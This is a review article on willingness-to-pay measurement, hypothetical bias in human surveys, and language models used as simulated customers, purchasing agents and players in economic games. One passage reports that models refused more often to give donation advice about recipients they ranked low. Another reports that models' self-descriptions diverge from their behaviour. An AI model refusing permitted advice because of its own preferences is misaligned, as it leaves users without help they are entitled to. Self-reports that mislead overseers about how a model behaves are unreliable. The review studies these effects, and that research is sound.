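# Language Models' Answers to Hypothetical Willingness-to-Pay Questions and Simulated Economic Choices

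## Willingness to pay, hypothetical questions and simulated respondents

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will answer the question "Would you give $20 to this charity?" although they have no money to give. Companies and researchers have found uses for such answers. A firm setting a price wants to know how many customers would buy at $20 and how many at $25. A model instructed to respond as a customer can answer thousands of such questions in an afternoon, for much less than a survey panel costs. Survey researchers test questionnaires on models before paying people to fill them in. Purchasing agents, programs in which a language model shops for a user, make such choices with the user's real money.

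Part of the difficulty in interpreting a language model's "yes" to a willingness-to-pay question also arises with people, who sometimes say they would spend money and then don't. Economists have compared hypothetical with actual payments since at least 1972, when Peter Bohm published an early experiment on the subject. Researchers who study language models have adopted the economists' vocabulary and most of their methods.

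### Willingness to pay and willingness to accept

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give up in money to get something. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, add that at exactly this price the person is indifferent between buying and not buying. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a person would take in money to give something up. If *u* stands for how well off a person is with a given amount of money and with (1) or without (0) the good, and *y* for the money the person starts with, the two definitions are:

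- WTP: *u*(*y* − WTP, 1) = *u*(*y*, 0)
- WTA: *u*(*y* + WTA, 0) = *u*(*y*, 1)

The lowest price at which people would sell something (willingness to accept, or WTA) is regularly higher than the most they would pay for it (willingness to pay, or WTP), although the two should be close for a cheap item that any shop sells (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021, *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*). One explanation is that income limits what people can pay but not what they can demand; another is that people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. Dean, Ortoleva and colleagues (2017), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated than You Think*, ran a survey with real incentives on a representative sample of 3,000 US adults and found that WTP and WTA for the same lottery were at best slightly correlated. A study that asks respondents for a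 selling price therefore doesn't measure what they would pay.

### Ways of asking

Researchers can ask about willingness to pay directly or work it out from choices between products, and they can do either with or without real money. The table gives an example of each common method.

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Open question | "What is the most you would pay for this coffee maker?" |
| Yes or no at a stated price | "Would you buy this coffee maker for $40?" |
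| List of prices | "Mark every price at which you would buy it: $20, $30, $40, $50." |
| Conjoint study | "Which would you take: the ten-cup model at $40, the six-cup model at $25, or neither?" |
| Real payment | "Name your highest price. We then draw a price at random, and if it is no higher than yours, you buy at the price we drew." |

An open question yields a figure directly, but few people already have one in mind. A yes-or-no question is easier to answer but gives less information, since a "yes" at $40 shows only that WTP is at least $40. Researchers therefore show different people different prices and plot the share who say yes at each one, or follow up with a second, higher or lower price.

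The price in the question also influences the answer. Burone and Leitner (2025), in *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay*, asked 1,494 people in Spain whether they would give up part of their consumption for perfect health. The first question named a sacrifice of 12.5, 25 or 50 percent, chosen at random. The second adjusted the amount, and the third asked for an exact figure. Burone and Leitner estimated the first amount's effect on the final figure at 29 to 43 percent, depending on the statistical model. They could not distinguish the second amount's effect from zero.

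In a conjoint study the price is one feature among several, and the respondent chooses many times between products that differ in all of them. From these choices the researcher estimates how much each feature and each price adds to or takes from a product's appeal. WTP for a product is then the highest price *p* that satisfies

*u*(features) + *u*(*p*) ≥ *u*(neither),

where *u*(*p*) falls as the price rises. The option of choosing nothing matters here, because without it the researcher learns which product people prefer but not whether they would buy one at all.

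The real-payment example in the table is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, named after the three economists who proposed it in 1964. It gives people a reason to be truthful. Suppose the coffee maker is worth $30 to someone. If she names $40 and the randomly drawn price is $35, she has to pay $5 more than it is worth to her. If she names $20 and the price is $25, she misses a purchase that would have left her $5 better off. Naming $30 avoids both mistakes, because her figure decides whether she buys but not what she pays. A Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, works on the same principle. Researchers can also give conjoint studies real consequences by picking one of a respondent's choices at random and carrying it out.

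### Hypothetical bias in people

Stated preferences are the answers people give without having to pay, and revealed preferences are those a researcher infers from choices with real consequences. Researchers still use stated preferences because they often can't observe revealed ones. A company has no sales data for a product it hasn't built, and there is no market for clean coastlines. Much of the interest in the subject dates from the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, when lawyers had to put a money value on damage to Alaskan waters and wildlife.

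Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real. Researchers usually express it as a ratio, hypothetical willingness to pay (WTP) divided by real WTP, so 1 means no bias and 1.5 means people overstate their WTP by half.

Hypothetical and real donations to charity also differ. *Individual Determinants of Hypothetical Bias in Charitable Giving* (2025) surveyed 1,650 US respondents, who read about a fictional charity that ran refugee camps. They tended to be more generous when asked for a hypothetical future donation than when asked for an immediate real one. More religious and more highly educated respondents were among those more likely to promise a gift and then decline to make it. *Mind the Gap* compared stated donations with answers to an actual request and found that they differed both in how many people would give and in how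 much. The difference was larger for people who got more warm glow from giving and also varied with their expectations of what others would do.

Other experiments find no average gap between real and hypothetical choices. In *Paying £1 or nothing in dictator games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2024) had 1,195 people decide how to split £1 with a stranger. The payment was certain for some, had a one-in-ten chance of being real for others, and was imaginary for the rest. Average giving did not differ significantly between the groups, but hypothetical answers bunched more closely around the equal split. The published version, *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026), repeats that finding with 308 people and £5. A hypothetical question can thus give the right average but understate how much people differ.

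### How large the bias is

Several teams have pooled the experiments in meta-analyses, statistical summaries of many studies at once. Their headline figures are far apart.

| Meta-analysis | Material | Hypothetical WTP ÷ real WTP |
|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet, 2001 | 29 studies | about 3 on average |
| Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, 2005 | 28 studies, 83 comparisons | mean 2.60, median 1.35 |
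| Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias* | 132 studies | about 2 on average |
| Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* | 87 studies, 462 comparisons | mean 2.11, median 1.41 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020 | 77 studies, 115 comparisons | 1.21 on average |

Much of the disagreement comes from a few extreme experiments. In the data that Murphy and colleagues collected, the ratios of stated to actual payments run from 0.76 to 25.08, and a few very large ones pull the mean to nearly twice the median. Schmidt and Bijmolt dropped two outliers, including an experiment in which people stated $109 and paid $12. They also averaged the logarithms of the ratios, which reduces the influence of large values. For three experiments with ratios of 1, 1 and 8, the ordinary mean is 3.3, the median is 1, and averaging the logarithms and converting back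 gives 2. All three are valid summaries, but the median is the better guide to what happens in a typical experiment.

The choice of experiments also affects the estimated bias. List and Gallet included some that measured WTA. Murphy and colleagues traced two of those observations to a single study with ratios at least 17 times the mean of the other WTA results. That study had also used different methods for the hypothetical and real questions, so nobody can tell how much of its gap was hypothetical bias. Murphy and colleagues kept only WTP experiments that used the same method for both questions, which cut 59 candidate studies to 28. Schmidt and Bijmolt included only consumer goods and services, leaving out the environmental and other public goods that much of the earlier literature covers.

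People may also exaggerate more as the amounts grow. The simplest equation that Murphy and colleagues fitted to their data is

ln(actual) = 0.199 + 0.498 × ln(stated) + 0.046 × ln(stated)².

This formula predicts an actual payment of $3.89 for a stated $7.18, the median in their data, and $10.24 for a stated $26.55, the mean. For the $20 in the charity question, it predicts about $8.20. These predictions are rough. Elsewhere in the paper, the same team reports a ratio of almost exactly 1 for a stated $10, which the formula does not reproduce, and they warn that their results change with the specification. Schmidt and Bijmolt found a weaker effect in the same direction.

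Meta-analyses disagree about whether choice tasks produce less bias than direct questions. Murphy and colleagues found less bias with choice-based methods, and Penn and Hu found the same for choice experiments. Schmidt and Bijmolt found more. For an everyday product, their model predicts that direct questions overstate willingness to pay by 9 percent and conjoint-type methods by 19 percent. For specialty goods, the figures are 28 and 40 percent. The results conflict partly because the meta-analyses classify methods differently. Murphy and colleagues counted a yes-or-no question at a stated price as a choice method, whereas Schmidt and Bijmolt counted it as a direct question.

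The bias also depends on what people are asked to value. In their review of 58 articles on choice experiments, Haghani and colleagues found that it was often negligible in health, widespread in consumer and transport research, and mixed in environmental valuation. In one experiment they describe, people overstated what they would contribute to a wildlife campaign but not what they would pay for a voucher, possibly because claiming to be generous to wildlife is flattering. Many studies also found bias in whether people would buy at all and in their total WTP, but not in how they traded one feature against another. For example, someone may overstate how likely she is to buy a coffee maker but accurately report that a larger one is worth $10 more to her.

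All these ratios use payment in an experiment as the measure of true willingness to pay. Wuyang Hu, co-author of the 2018 meta-analysis, told Crane (2018, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to spend*) that he is somewhat skeptical of the "real" figures, since participants may know they are being watched. The true gap could therefore be larger.

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, argues that the usual test for hypothetical bias does not help in studies that measure the effect of a change, such as a new label on a package. Suppose people would pay $3.00 for an unlabelled product whether the money is real or not, and a sustainability label raises the figure to $4.00 in a hypothetical survey but only to $3.10 with real money. A test on the unlabelled product would find no bias,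 yet the survey would overstate the label's effect tenfold. Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that had varied both the stakes and a treatment, and found that the bias in average outcomes often differed from the bias in treatment effects, sometimes with the opposite sign. Agreement on an average price is therefore weak evidence that a hypothetical method will correctly measure the response to a change.

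### Remedies used with human respondents

The best-known remedy is a "cheap talk" script, read before the questions begin, which describes the bias, suggests why people overstate, and asks respondents to answer as they would if they had to pay. Crane reports that Penn and Hu found such scripts closed 41 percent of the gap. A later meta-analysis, *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2019), found that the scripts work better when combined with a reminder of the respondent's budget and of other things the money could buy. They also work better where the initial bias was large, so a script may have no effect in a trial only because there was little bias to correct.

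Researchers sometimes remind participants in conjoint studies that "neither" is an acceptable answer. In the second part of their study, Haghani and colleagues review 56 tests of remedies for hypothetical bias, including one on novel foods in which repeating this reminder before every choice removed or reduced the bias. It is less certain that oaths work. In a hypothetical auction, people who had sworn to answer honestly bid more sincerely than people who bid real money, but an oath left WTP unchanged in three of four trials using conjoint-type experiments.

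Two other methods look much stronger in the figures that Crane reports. One asks respondents afterwards how sure they are of their answers and discounts the doubtful ones, which closed 99 percent of the gap. The other makes the answer count for a real decision, or at least persuades respondents that it will, and closed 95 percent. In theory, a respondent answers truthfully if she believes both that the survey may influence a decision she cares about and that she may have to pay as a result. These beliefs can have opposite effects on stated WTP. In a renewable energy study cited in a review by Haghani and colleagues, people who thought the survey would influence policy stated a higher WTP, while people who thought they might have to pay stated a lower one. Haghani and colleagues also warn that the wrong adjustment for certainty can make the bias worse.

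About half of the trials in that review had no real payments to compare with. In those trials, researchers showed that a script lowered stated WTP and took the drop as an improvement because they assumed the original answers were too high. That assumption is reasonable for charitable gifts but poor for goods whose stated WTP has little bias, where a script can push answers below what people would pay. The same caution applies to similar instructions that researchers have tried on language models.

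### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws the next token according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get a "yes" on one run and a "no" on the next. Researchers often ask the model a question hundreds of times in separate conversations and record the share of each answer.

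A setting called temperature controls how far the draws spread. If *z* is a token's score and *T* the temperature, the probability of token *i* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

Suppose a model that can answer only "yes" or "no" says yes 70 percent of the time at a temperature of 1. Asked the same question, the same model says yes about 84 percent of the time at 0.5, about 60 percent at 2, and every time as the temperature approaches zero. The 70 percent figure describes one model's output under one wording and one setting, and it does not by itself mean that 70 people in 100 would give.

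To get answers closer to those of actual people, researchers write persona prompts, which tell the model what kind of person to answer as. For example, a prompt might say, "You are a 52-year-old nurse in Ohio with a household income of $60,000. Would you give $20 to this charity?" A model that answers a survey this way is a simulated respondent. A researcher can create a simulated sample by varying the age, income and other details across prompts.

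A model's training influences its answers whatever persona it is given. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, including much that people have written about prices, purchases and good causes. They then train it on example answers and on ratings of its own replies, so that it behaves as a helpful and polite assistant. Raters judge whether a reply is useful, accurate or harmless, but they do not normally check a simulated customer's "yes" against what a real customer bought.

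## What a model's answer to "would you pay?" can stand for

Suppose a researcher asks a language model, "Would you pay $9 for this travel mug?" and the model answers "yes". That answer can stand for at least four things: the assistant's own disposition, a decision to buy on a user's behalf, a prediction of what a person would say in a survey, or a prediction of what a person would pay.

An invented customer, Ana, shows how the right answer differs between them. In a survey, Ana would say she'd pay up to $10 for the mug, but in a shop she would pay $8 at most. Her café takes 50 cents off every coffee for customers who bring a mug, and she buys 25 coffees a month, but she has never worked out how much she would save. She has told her purchasing agent to buy anything that pays for itself within a month.

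| What the answer stands for | Right answer at $9 | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's own disposition | Whatever fits the model's other choices | The model's behaviour elsewhere |
| A decision on Ana's behalf | Yes, because the mug saves her $12.50 in the first month | Ana's instructions and interests |
| A prediction of what Ana would say | Yes, because $9 is less than $10 | Her survey answer |
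| A prediction of what Ana would pay | No, because $9 is more than $8 | Her purchases |

Prompts often don't specify which of the two predictions the model should make. "You are a customer. Would you buy this mug for $9?" could be a request for either one, and the model may still answer as a polite assistant would.

### Preferences without a budget

Taken literally, a language model's own willingness to pay (WTP) is undefined, because the model gives up nothing by answering "yes" and does not consume the good. Even if the prompt gives it a budget of $50, it is no worse off after spending the money.

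A model can still tend to choose some things over others, and in one tradition of economics that is enough to speak of preferences. If someone's choices are consistent, an economist can describe them as maximising a utility function without asking what the person feels. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, apply this approach to twelve models. They require each model to answer with a single token, such as A or B, and point out that the temperature formula then matches a standard economic model of human choice, the conditional logit. In that model, a person picks the option with the highest value of

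*U*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ + *T* × *ε*ᵢ,

where *u*ᵢ is the option's utility, *ε*ᵢ is random noise and *T* sets how much the noise matters. In a language model, *u*ᵢ is the token's score and *T* is the temperature. Economists have to estimate a person's utilities from her choices, but researchers can read the scores of an openly available model directly.

The formula fits any language model, however erratic its choices, so it can't show that a model has stable preferences. To look for stable preferences, Buchanan and Foster tested whether models chose consistently among investment portfolios with different expected returns and risks. When one portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk, all twelve models preferred it. They rarely chose A over B, B over C and C over A. All were averse to risk, though the strength of their aversion varied almost fourfold between models.

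The models did worse when the researchers changed things that should not matter. When offered two identical portfolios, most models strongly favoured one because of its label or position. Adding a third, clearly inferior portfolio changed the odds of their choosing one of the original two over the other. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not, and that this instability shows only when two options are almost equally attractive. That is a serious problem for measuring WTP, because WTP is the price at which a buyer is indifferent between buying and not buying.

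A yes-or-no question about a price forces a model to choose, which can also make its preference look firmer than it is. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026), which shares its title with the donation study described earlier, asked 24 models to choose between values such as truthfulness and privacy, first in the abstract and then in concrete dilemmas. When the abstract questions also allowed "equal" and "depends", models gave one of those two answers 48 to 100 percent of the time. Excluding these answers made the remaining ones better predictors of forced choices in the dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When the dilemmas allowed neutral answers too, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below, because few definite choices remained.

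A further objection is that people's preferences also move them to act. *do llms have desires*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested whether this holds for seven models. Each model first chose between many pairs of outcomes, which gave a coherent ranking. It was then given writing tasks and told that good work would bring about an outcome from the top or the bottom of its ranking. No model wrote reliably better for an outcome it had ranked highly, even when the outcome was saving 1,000 lives. Telling the models to try harder did improve their writing, so they had room to improve. One commenter suggested that the models recognised the scenarios as fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes in the same prompts did make the writing worse.

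Models' preferences affect the advice they give. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five unnamed frontier models rank 72 potential donation recipients. In separate conversations, the models advised users to give to the recipients they had ranked highly, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. They also refused more often to give advice about recipients they had ranked low. The researchers acknowledged in the prompt that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. Preferences had small and inconsistent effects on reading questions where correct answers would earn money for a recipient, and the researchers found no effects on longer tasks.

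These findings are compatible if a model's preference means that it tends to select and recommend certain options but does not work harder for them. Calling this tendency a "preference" is reasonable as long as no one infers a dollar value from it.

The tendency has consequences when the model spends someone else's money. No user can give a purchasing or investment agent instructions for every case, so the model's default fills the gaps. If Ana asks an agent to invest her savings and doesn't mention risk, her portfolio will depend on which company's model she uses. Buchanan and Foster also showed that developers can change this default. They fine-tuned a small Llama model towards two levels of risk aversion, 0.0001 and 0.0045 on their scale, and measured 0.000087 and 0.00456 on choices it had not seen in training. The default therefore reflects how a developer trained the model and may not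 match what the user wants.

### Self-descriptions and behaviour

A model's description of itself as thrifty or impulsive may not match the choices it recommends. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) had 25 models rate their agreement with statements from psychological questionnaires. They then wrote realistic requests for advice in which one course of action fitted the statement and the other contradicted it. All 25 models placed themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This comparison used only dilemmas on which people disagreed, so the models were not just following an obvious norm.

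In another dilemma, a user has five minutes to book a discounted trip to Iceland and hasn't checked her savings or work schedule. All the human participants preferred to wait, but xAI's Grok 4 recommended booking.

The problem might be the questionnaires, which psychologists wrote for people. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, therefore wrote 300 new items about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and 151 people rated samples of the models' actual replies. The self-descriptions were highly repeatable, but their average correlation with the human ratings was only 0.09. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while the raters found it slightly more guarded. Self-reported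 wordiness had the strongest correlation with the ratings, at 0.40, but it barely predicted how many words a model wrote. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) had also found that stable self-reported traits did not consistently predict what models did in tasks.

Questions about specific intentions predict a model's behaviour better than broad personality scores do, at least when the model can still read its earlier answers. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about intentions such as how carefully they would turn over cards in a game of risk, and then had them do the task. When both steps took place in the same conversation, the correlation between intention and behaviour averaged 0.40 across three tasks, about as high as in people. Broad personality scores predicted almost nothing. When the task took place in a new conversation,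 the link between intention and behaviour disappeared for most models. A customer survey and a later purchase by an agent would normally be separate conversations too.

Some evidence suggests that models can report what drives their choices. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to give particular weights to the attributes of options. The weights the models then reported had correlations of about 0.5 with the ones that guided their choices. This is encouraging because conjoint studies estimate similar weights. However, the result covers only two older models with preferences instilled by fine-tuning, so observing a model's choices is still safer than asking the model to describe them.

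### Homo silicus

A model might still predict what people would buy by simulating buyers whose preferences it doesn't share, as a novelist can write a convincing miser without being one. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023; last revised February 2026) is the best-known case for trying this. Horton and colleagues call the simulated person *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory. Economists give *Homo economicus* a budget, preferences and information, and deduce what it would do. Horton and colleagues propose putting the same things into a prompt and seeing what the model does.

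Horton and colleagues expect the results to resemble human behaviour because models' training text contains many discussions of what to buy, how to bargain and what to do when prices rise, as well as much of the published research in social science. In one demonstration, they used a well-known survey question about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. About 82 percent of the original human respondents had called this unfair. They put the question to GPT-4 with personas ranging from socialist to libertarian and with new prices from $16 to $100. Left-leaning personas objected more than right-leaning ones, and larger increases generally drew more objections.

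Horton and colleagues liken such simulations to economic theory. A researcher can use a simulation to identify a possible mechanism or try out an experiment cheaply, but she still has to confirm the result with people. Horton and colleagues consider simulations most reliable where text covers the subject well and the researcher can test the simulated agents on a related question with known human answers.

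### The argument for substitution

Using simulated answers in place of customer data requires a stronger argument. Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025), in *Using LLMs for Market Research*, state its central hypothesis: a model's survey answers partly reflect what the customers in its training text would have answered. They do not recommend replacing human respondents. Someone who wanted to do so, and to set prices by the results, would have to accept five premises:

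1. Training text records how much people value things.
2. The model learns the distribution of these valuations, including how they vary.
3. Training as an assistant leaves that distribution retrievable.
4. A survey question retrieves it, and not list prices or politeness.
5. Survey answers track what people pay.

**Text as a record of valuations.** People choose what to write, and economists have long trusted purchases more than statements. Horton and colleagues reply that training text also contains records of purchases and people's private reasoning about them. They add that economists' questions place few demands on the sample, since people everywhere buy less when prices rise. This is a good defence of simulations that test whether demand falls with price. A firm choosing between $9 and $12 needs to know how much demand falls, and the text contains less evidence about that, partly because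 people who see a price and decide not to buy usually write nothing. Brand and colleagues also note that product reviews often leave out the price and the buyer's income, and that online comments are not a representative sample of sales.

Horton and colleagues argue that a model reproduces the range of what it has read, not just the average. If its training text contained millions of random numbers between 0 and 1, they say, it would produce numbers from the whole range instead of 0.5 every time. Training rewards a model for assigning accurate probabilities to text, but accuracy on familiar material may not extend to new cases. Horton and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Vafa and colleagues trained a model on New York taxi routes. The model predicted routes well, but the street map implied by its predictions had missing and invented streets, and its accuracy dropped sharply when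 the researchers added detours. A simulated customer may fail in the same way on a product that nobody has sold before.

**Retrieval after assistant training.** *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version trained further as an assistant. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in games with several rounds, such as haggling over a price. The base model did better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Telling the models to predict what a human would do, or to play a selfish character, did not close the gap. Shapira and colleagues think assistant training shifts predictions towards behaviour people approve of, while real players bluff and retaliate.

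The result reversed for decisions without a history, where assistant models won about four times as often as base models in one-round games and about twice as often in choices between lotteries. A single question about a mug is more like a lottery choice than haggling, so assistant training may do less damage there. But Shapira and colleagues scored the models by correlation, which ignores a constant error. A model that put every probability of buying ten points too high would get the same score as one with every probability right.

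A model asked what a mug is worth may simply reproduce retail prices from its training data. Brand and colleagues raise this concern about their own estimates for whole products, and concentrate instead on the value of single features, which product pages and reviews seldom state.

A model also fills in what the prompt leaves out. If a researcher raises the price of the mug from $9 to $30, the model may answer as if the $30 mug were better made, which mixes the effect of price with that of quality. Gui and Toubia described this problem in 2023, and a simulation by Horton and colleagues illustrates it. They asked models to hire a dishwasher, with and without a minimum wage of $15 an hour. The minimum wage raised the pay of the person hired by $1.31 when the prompt gave no typical wage and by $1.98 when it gave a typical wage of $12. Horton and colleagues point out that human participants also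 fill such gaps, but a simulation reproduces the human result only if the model fills them as people do.

Politeness is harder to remove. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 sales conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a verified payment. At several points in a conversation, a model was given the conversation so far and wrote the customer's next message. Another model rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). On average, the simulated messages overstated interest by 0.09 points for customers who later paid and 0.40 points for those who never did.

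Inferring payment from survey answers assumes that people would pay what they say they would, which is false to the extent that their answers show hypothetical bias. Most studies of simulated customers cannot detect this problem because they compare the model's answers with a human survey rather than with actual payments. Brand and colleagues say they use such surveys in lieu of "ground truth".

### Two gaps between a simulated answer and a payment

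The errors can accumulate. Suppose, with invented figures, that people pay $8 on average for the mug, say in a survey that they would pay $10, and that a model answering as a customer says $12. The gap between payment and stated answer is $2, the gap between stated and simulated answer is another $2, and the model overstates payment by $4. As ratios, the two gaps multiply:

simulated ÷ paid = (stated ÷ paid) × (simulated ÷ stated) = 1.25 × 1.20 = 1.50.

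If the survey is the target, improving the model can close only the second gap. A model that matched the survey would answer $10 and still overstate payment by 25 percent. Fine-tuning on survey answers has the same limit because it trains the model to reproduce the overstatement. Correcting only for hypothetical bias also leaves an error. Dividing the model's $12 by 1.25 gives $9.60, which is $1.60 more than the $8 people actually pay.

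The gaps can also point in opposite directions. A model that answered $8 would match what people pay but look inaccurate next to the survey, so a researcher who had only the survey would reject it in favour of one that answered $10. To find out which model was better, she would have to compare both with actual payments. Even then, a match for mugs might be a coincidence and not hold for charitable gifts.

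The second gap may also differ between customers. In Chen's conversations, it was more than four times as large for people who never paid as for people who did. If stated prices follow the same pattern, dividing every simulated answer by 1.5 would make buyers' valuations too low and leave non-buyers' valuations too high.

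## Donations, gifts and voluntary payments

A researcher can compare the $9 a model would pay for a travel mug with shop prices and with what the mug saves its owner. A gift has no such reference point because the giver gets no product in return. The answer could be any amount from zero to everything the giver has, so the model's default tendencies can affect it more.

Much of the evidence on how models give money comes from economic games, short exercises in which players divide money under fixed rules. Economists have run these games with people for decades, so the models' choices can be compared with those of many human players.

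### What people do in three games

In a dictator game, one player receives a sum, say $100, and decides how much to give a second player, who must accept the decision. A player who cared only about money would give nothing. *Can Machines Think Like Humans* (Ma, 2026) uses Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of these games as a benchmark. In the meta-analysis, 36 percent of people gave nothing, 17 percent gave exactly half, 5 percent gave everything, and the other 42 percent gave other amounts.

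In an ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept $1 out of $100, and a proposer who expected this would offer no more. But *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) summarises research in which responders often reject offers below 20 percent and proposers offer around 40 percent on average. Proposers also usually give more than in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse, which suggests that they raise their offers partly to avoid rejection.

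A public goods game resembles a fundraising appeal for something everyone can use, such as a park. In a common version, each of four players decides how much money to put into a shared fund, and every player then receives half of the fund's total. Suppose each player starts with $20. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with $40. If one keeps her $20 while the others contribute theirs, she ends up with $50 and they end up with $30 each. A player always makes the most money by contributing nothing, but people typically contribute around half of their money at first and less as the game goes on.

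### Equal splits from ChatGPT

The idea that language models are generous owes a lot to an early comparison of ChatGPT with human players. Mei, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 play each role in six games 30 times, in separate sessions. The human data came from 88,595 players on a platform for classroom experiments, most of them college and high school students. (Accounts of the study often mention more than 100,000 people, a figure that includes 19,719 who took a personality test.)

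GPT-4 gave away exactly half in every dictator session and offered exactly half in every ultimatum session. Both models contributed more to the public good than people did. Both always gave something as dictators and always contributed something to the public good, whereas many people gave or contributed nothing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round of this game in 92 percent of sessions, compared with 45 percent of people.

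Mei and colleagues reported that GPT-4 passed a kind of Turing test. They drew one of the model's actions and one person's action at random and checked which was more common among people. GPT-4's action was more common in 45 percent of pairings, less common in 31 percent, and tied in the rest. Passing this test doesn't require varied behaviour. As the researchers point out, a program that always made the most common human choice would win or tie every time, even though no group of people behaves that way.

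They also estimated how much weight each player put on the other's money. In their simplest formula, a player maximises

*b* × (own payoff) + (1 − *b*) × (partner's payoff),

where *b* = 1 describes a purely selfish player and *b* = 0 a purely selfless one. Across all games, *b* = 0.5 fitted both models best and *b* = 0.6 fitted people best. This formula can't explain GPT-4's equal splits, however, because at *b* = 0.5 every division of $100 has the same value. The researchers therefore also tried a version with square roots:

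(*b* × √own payoff + (1 − *b*) × √partner's payoff)².

With *b* = 0.5, keeping all $100 now scores 25 and an equal split scores 50, the highest possible score. A player with *b* = 0.6 would score highest by giving away about $31.

In the ultimatum game, the purely selfish weight, *b* = 1, fitted best. People reject low offers, so offering half can also be profitable. GPT-4 earned more than human players in that game and less in the other games. Its ultimatum offers are therefore weak evidence of generosity. Its dictator gifts are better evidence because recipients couldn't reject them. But half is the most obvious answer to any question about dividing money, and 30 identical answers can't show whether the model puts weight on the other player's payoff or just gives the conventional reply.

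The two models were 2023 versions. Matthew Jackson, one of the four researchers, cautioned in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Study finds ChatGPT’s latest bot behaves like humans, only better* that it was not clear how stable the models' behaviour would be or how they would act in other situations.

### Large differences between models

Later work with more models found no common level of generosity. In April 2026, Polachek and colleagues reported results for ten models in a version of an experiment that Andersen and colleagues had run in villages in northeast India. In the original, 916 participants played the ultimatum game for sums between 20 and 20,000 rupees. Polachek and colleagues reused the original instructions for the ultimatum game and adapted them for a dictator game. They tested each model 150 times on each combination of game, sum and starting wealth.

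| Player | Average ultimatum offer | Gave more when the other player could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | No |
| GPT-4o | 34% | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | Yes, except at the largest sum |
| GPT-4 | 23% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | Yes |
| Villagers | 19% | Not tested |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Yes |
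| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | No |

Two versions of Google's Gemini are near opposite ends of the table. The newer one offered 19 times as much as the older one, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Someone who had tested only Gemini 1.5 Pro would have concluded that language models offer little.

The villagers offered 19 percent on average, less than half of the around 40 percent that proposers offer in most ultimatum experiments. Andersen and colleagues wanted to see how responders react to poor offers, so they encouraged proposers to make them. Their instructions explained that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount, so the lowest offer would earn the proposer the most. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro look generous compared with the villagers, but average compared with proposers in ordinary ultimatum games. Perhaps the encouragement to offer little had less effect on these models than on the villagers.

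DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, followed the encouragement almost completely. It gave nothing in nearly every dictator game, and its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee. Its reasoning included discussion of how little it could offer without being turned down.

Ma found similar variety among ten models from 2024: GPT-4o and nine openly available models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3 families. Each played 10,000 dictator games with sums between $10 and $100. Most models' gifts clustered at nothing and half the sum, and larger models were not consistently more or less generous than smaller ones from the same family. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had the smoothest distribution of gifts, but it still differed from the human distribution.

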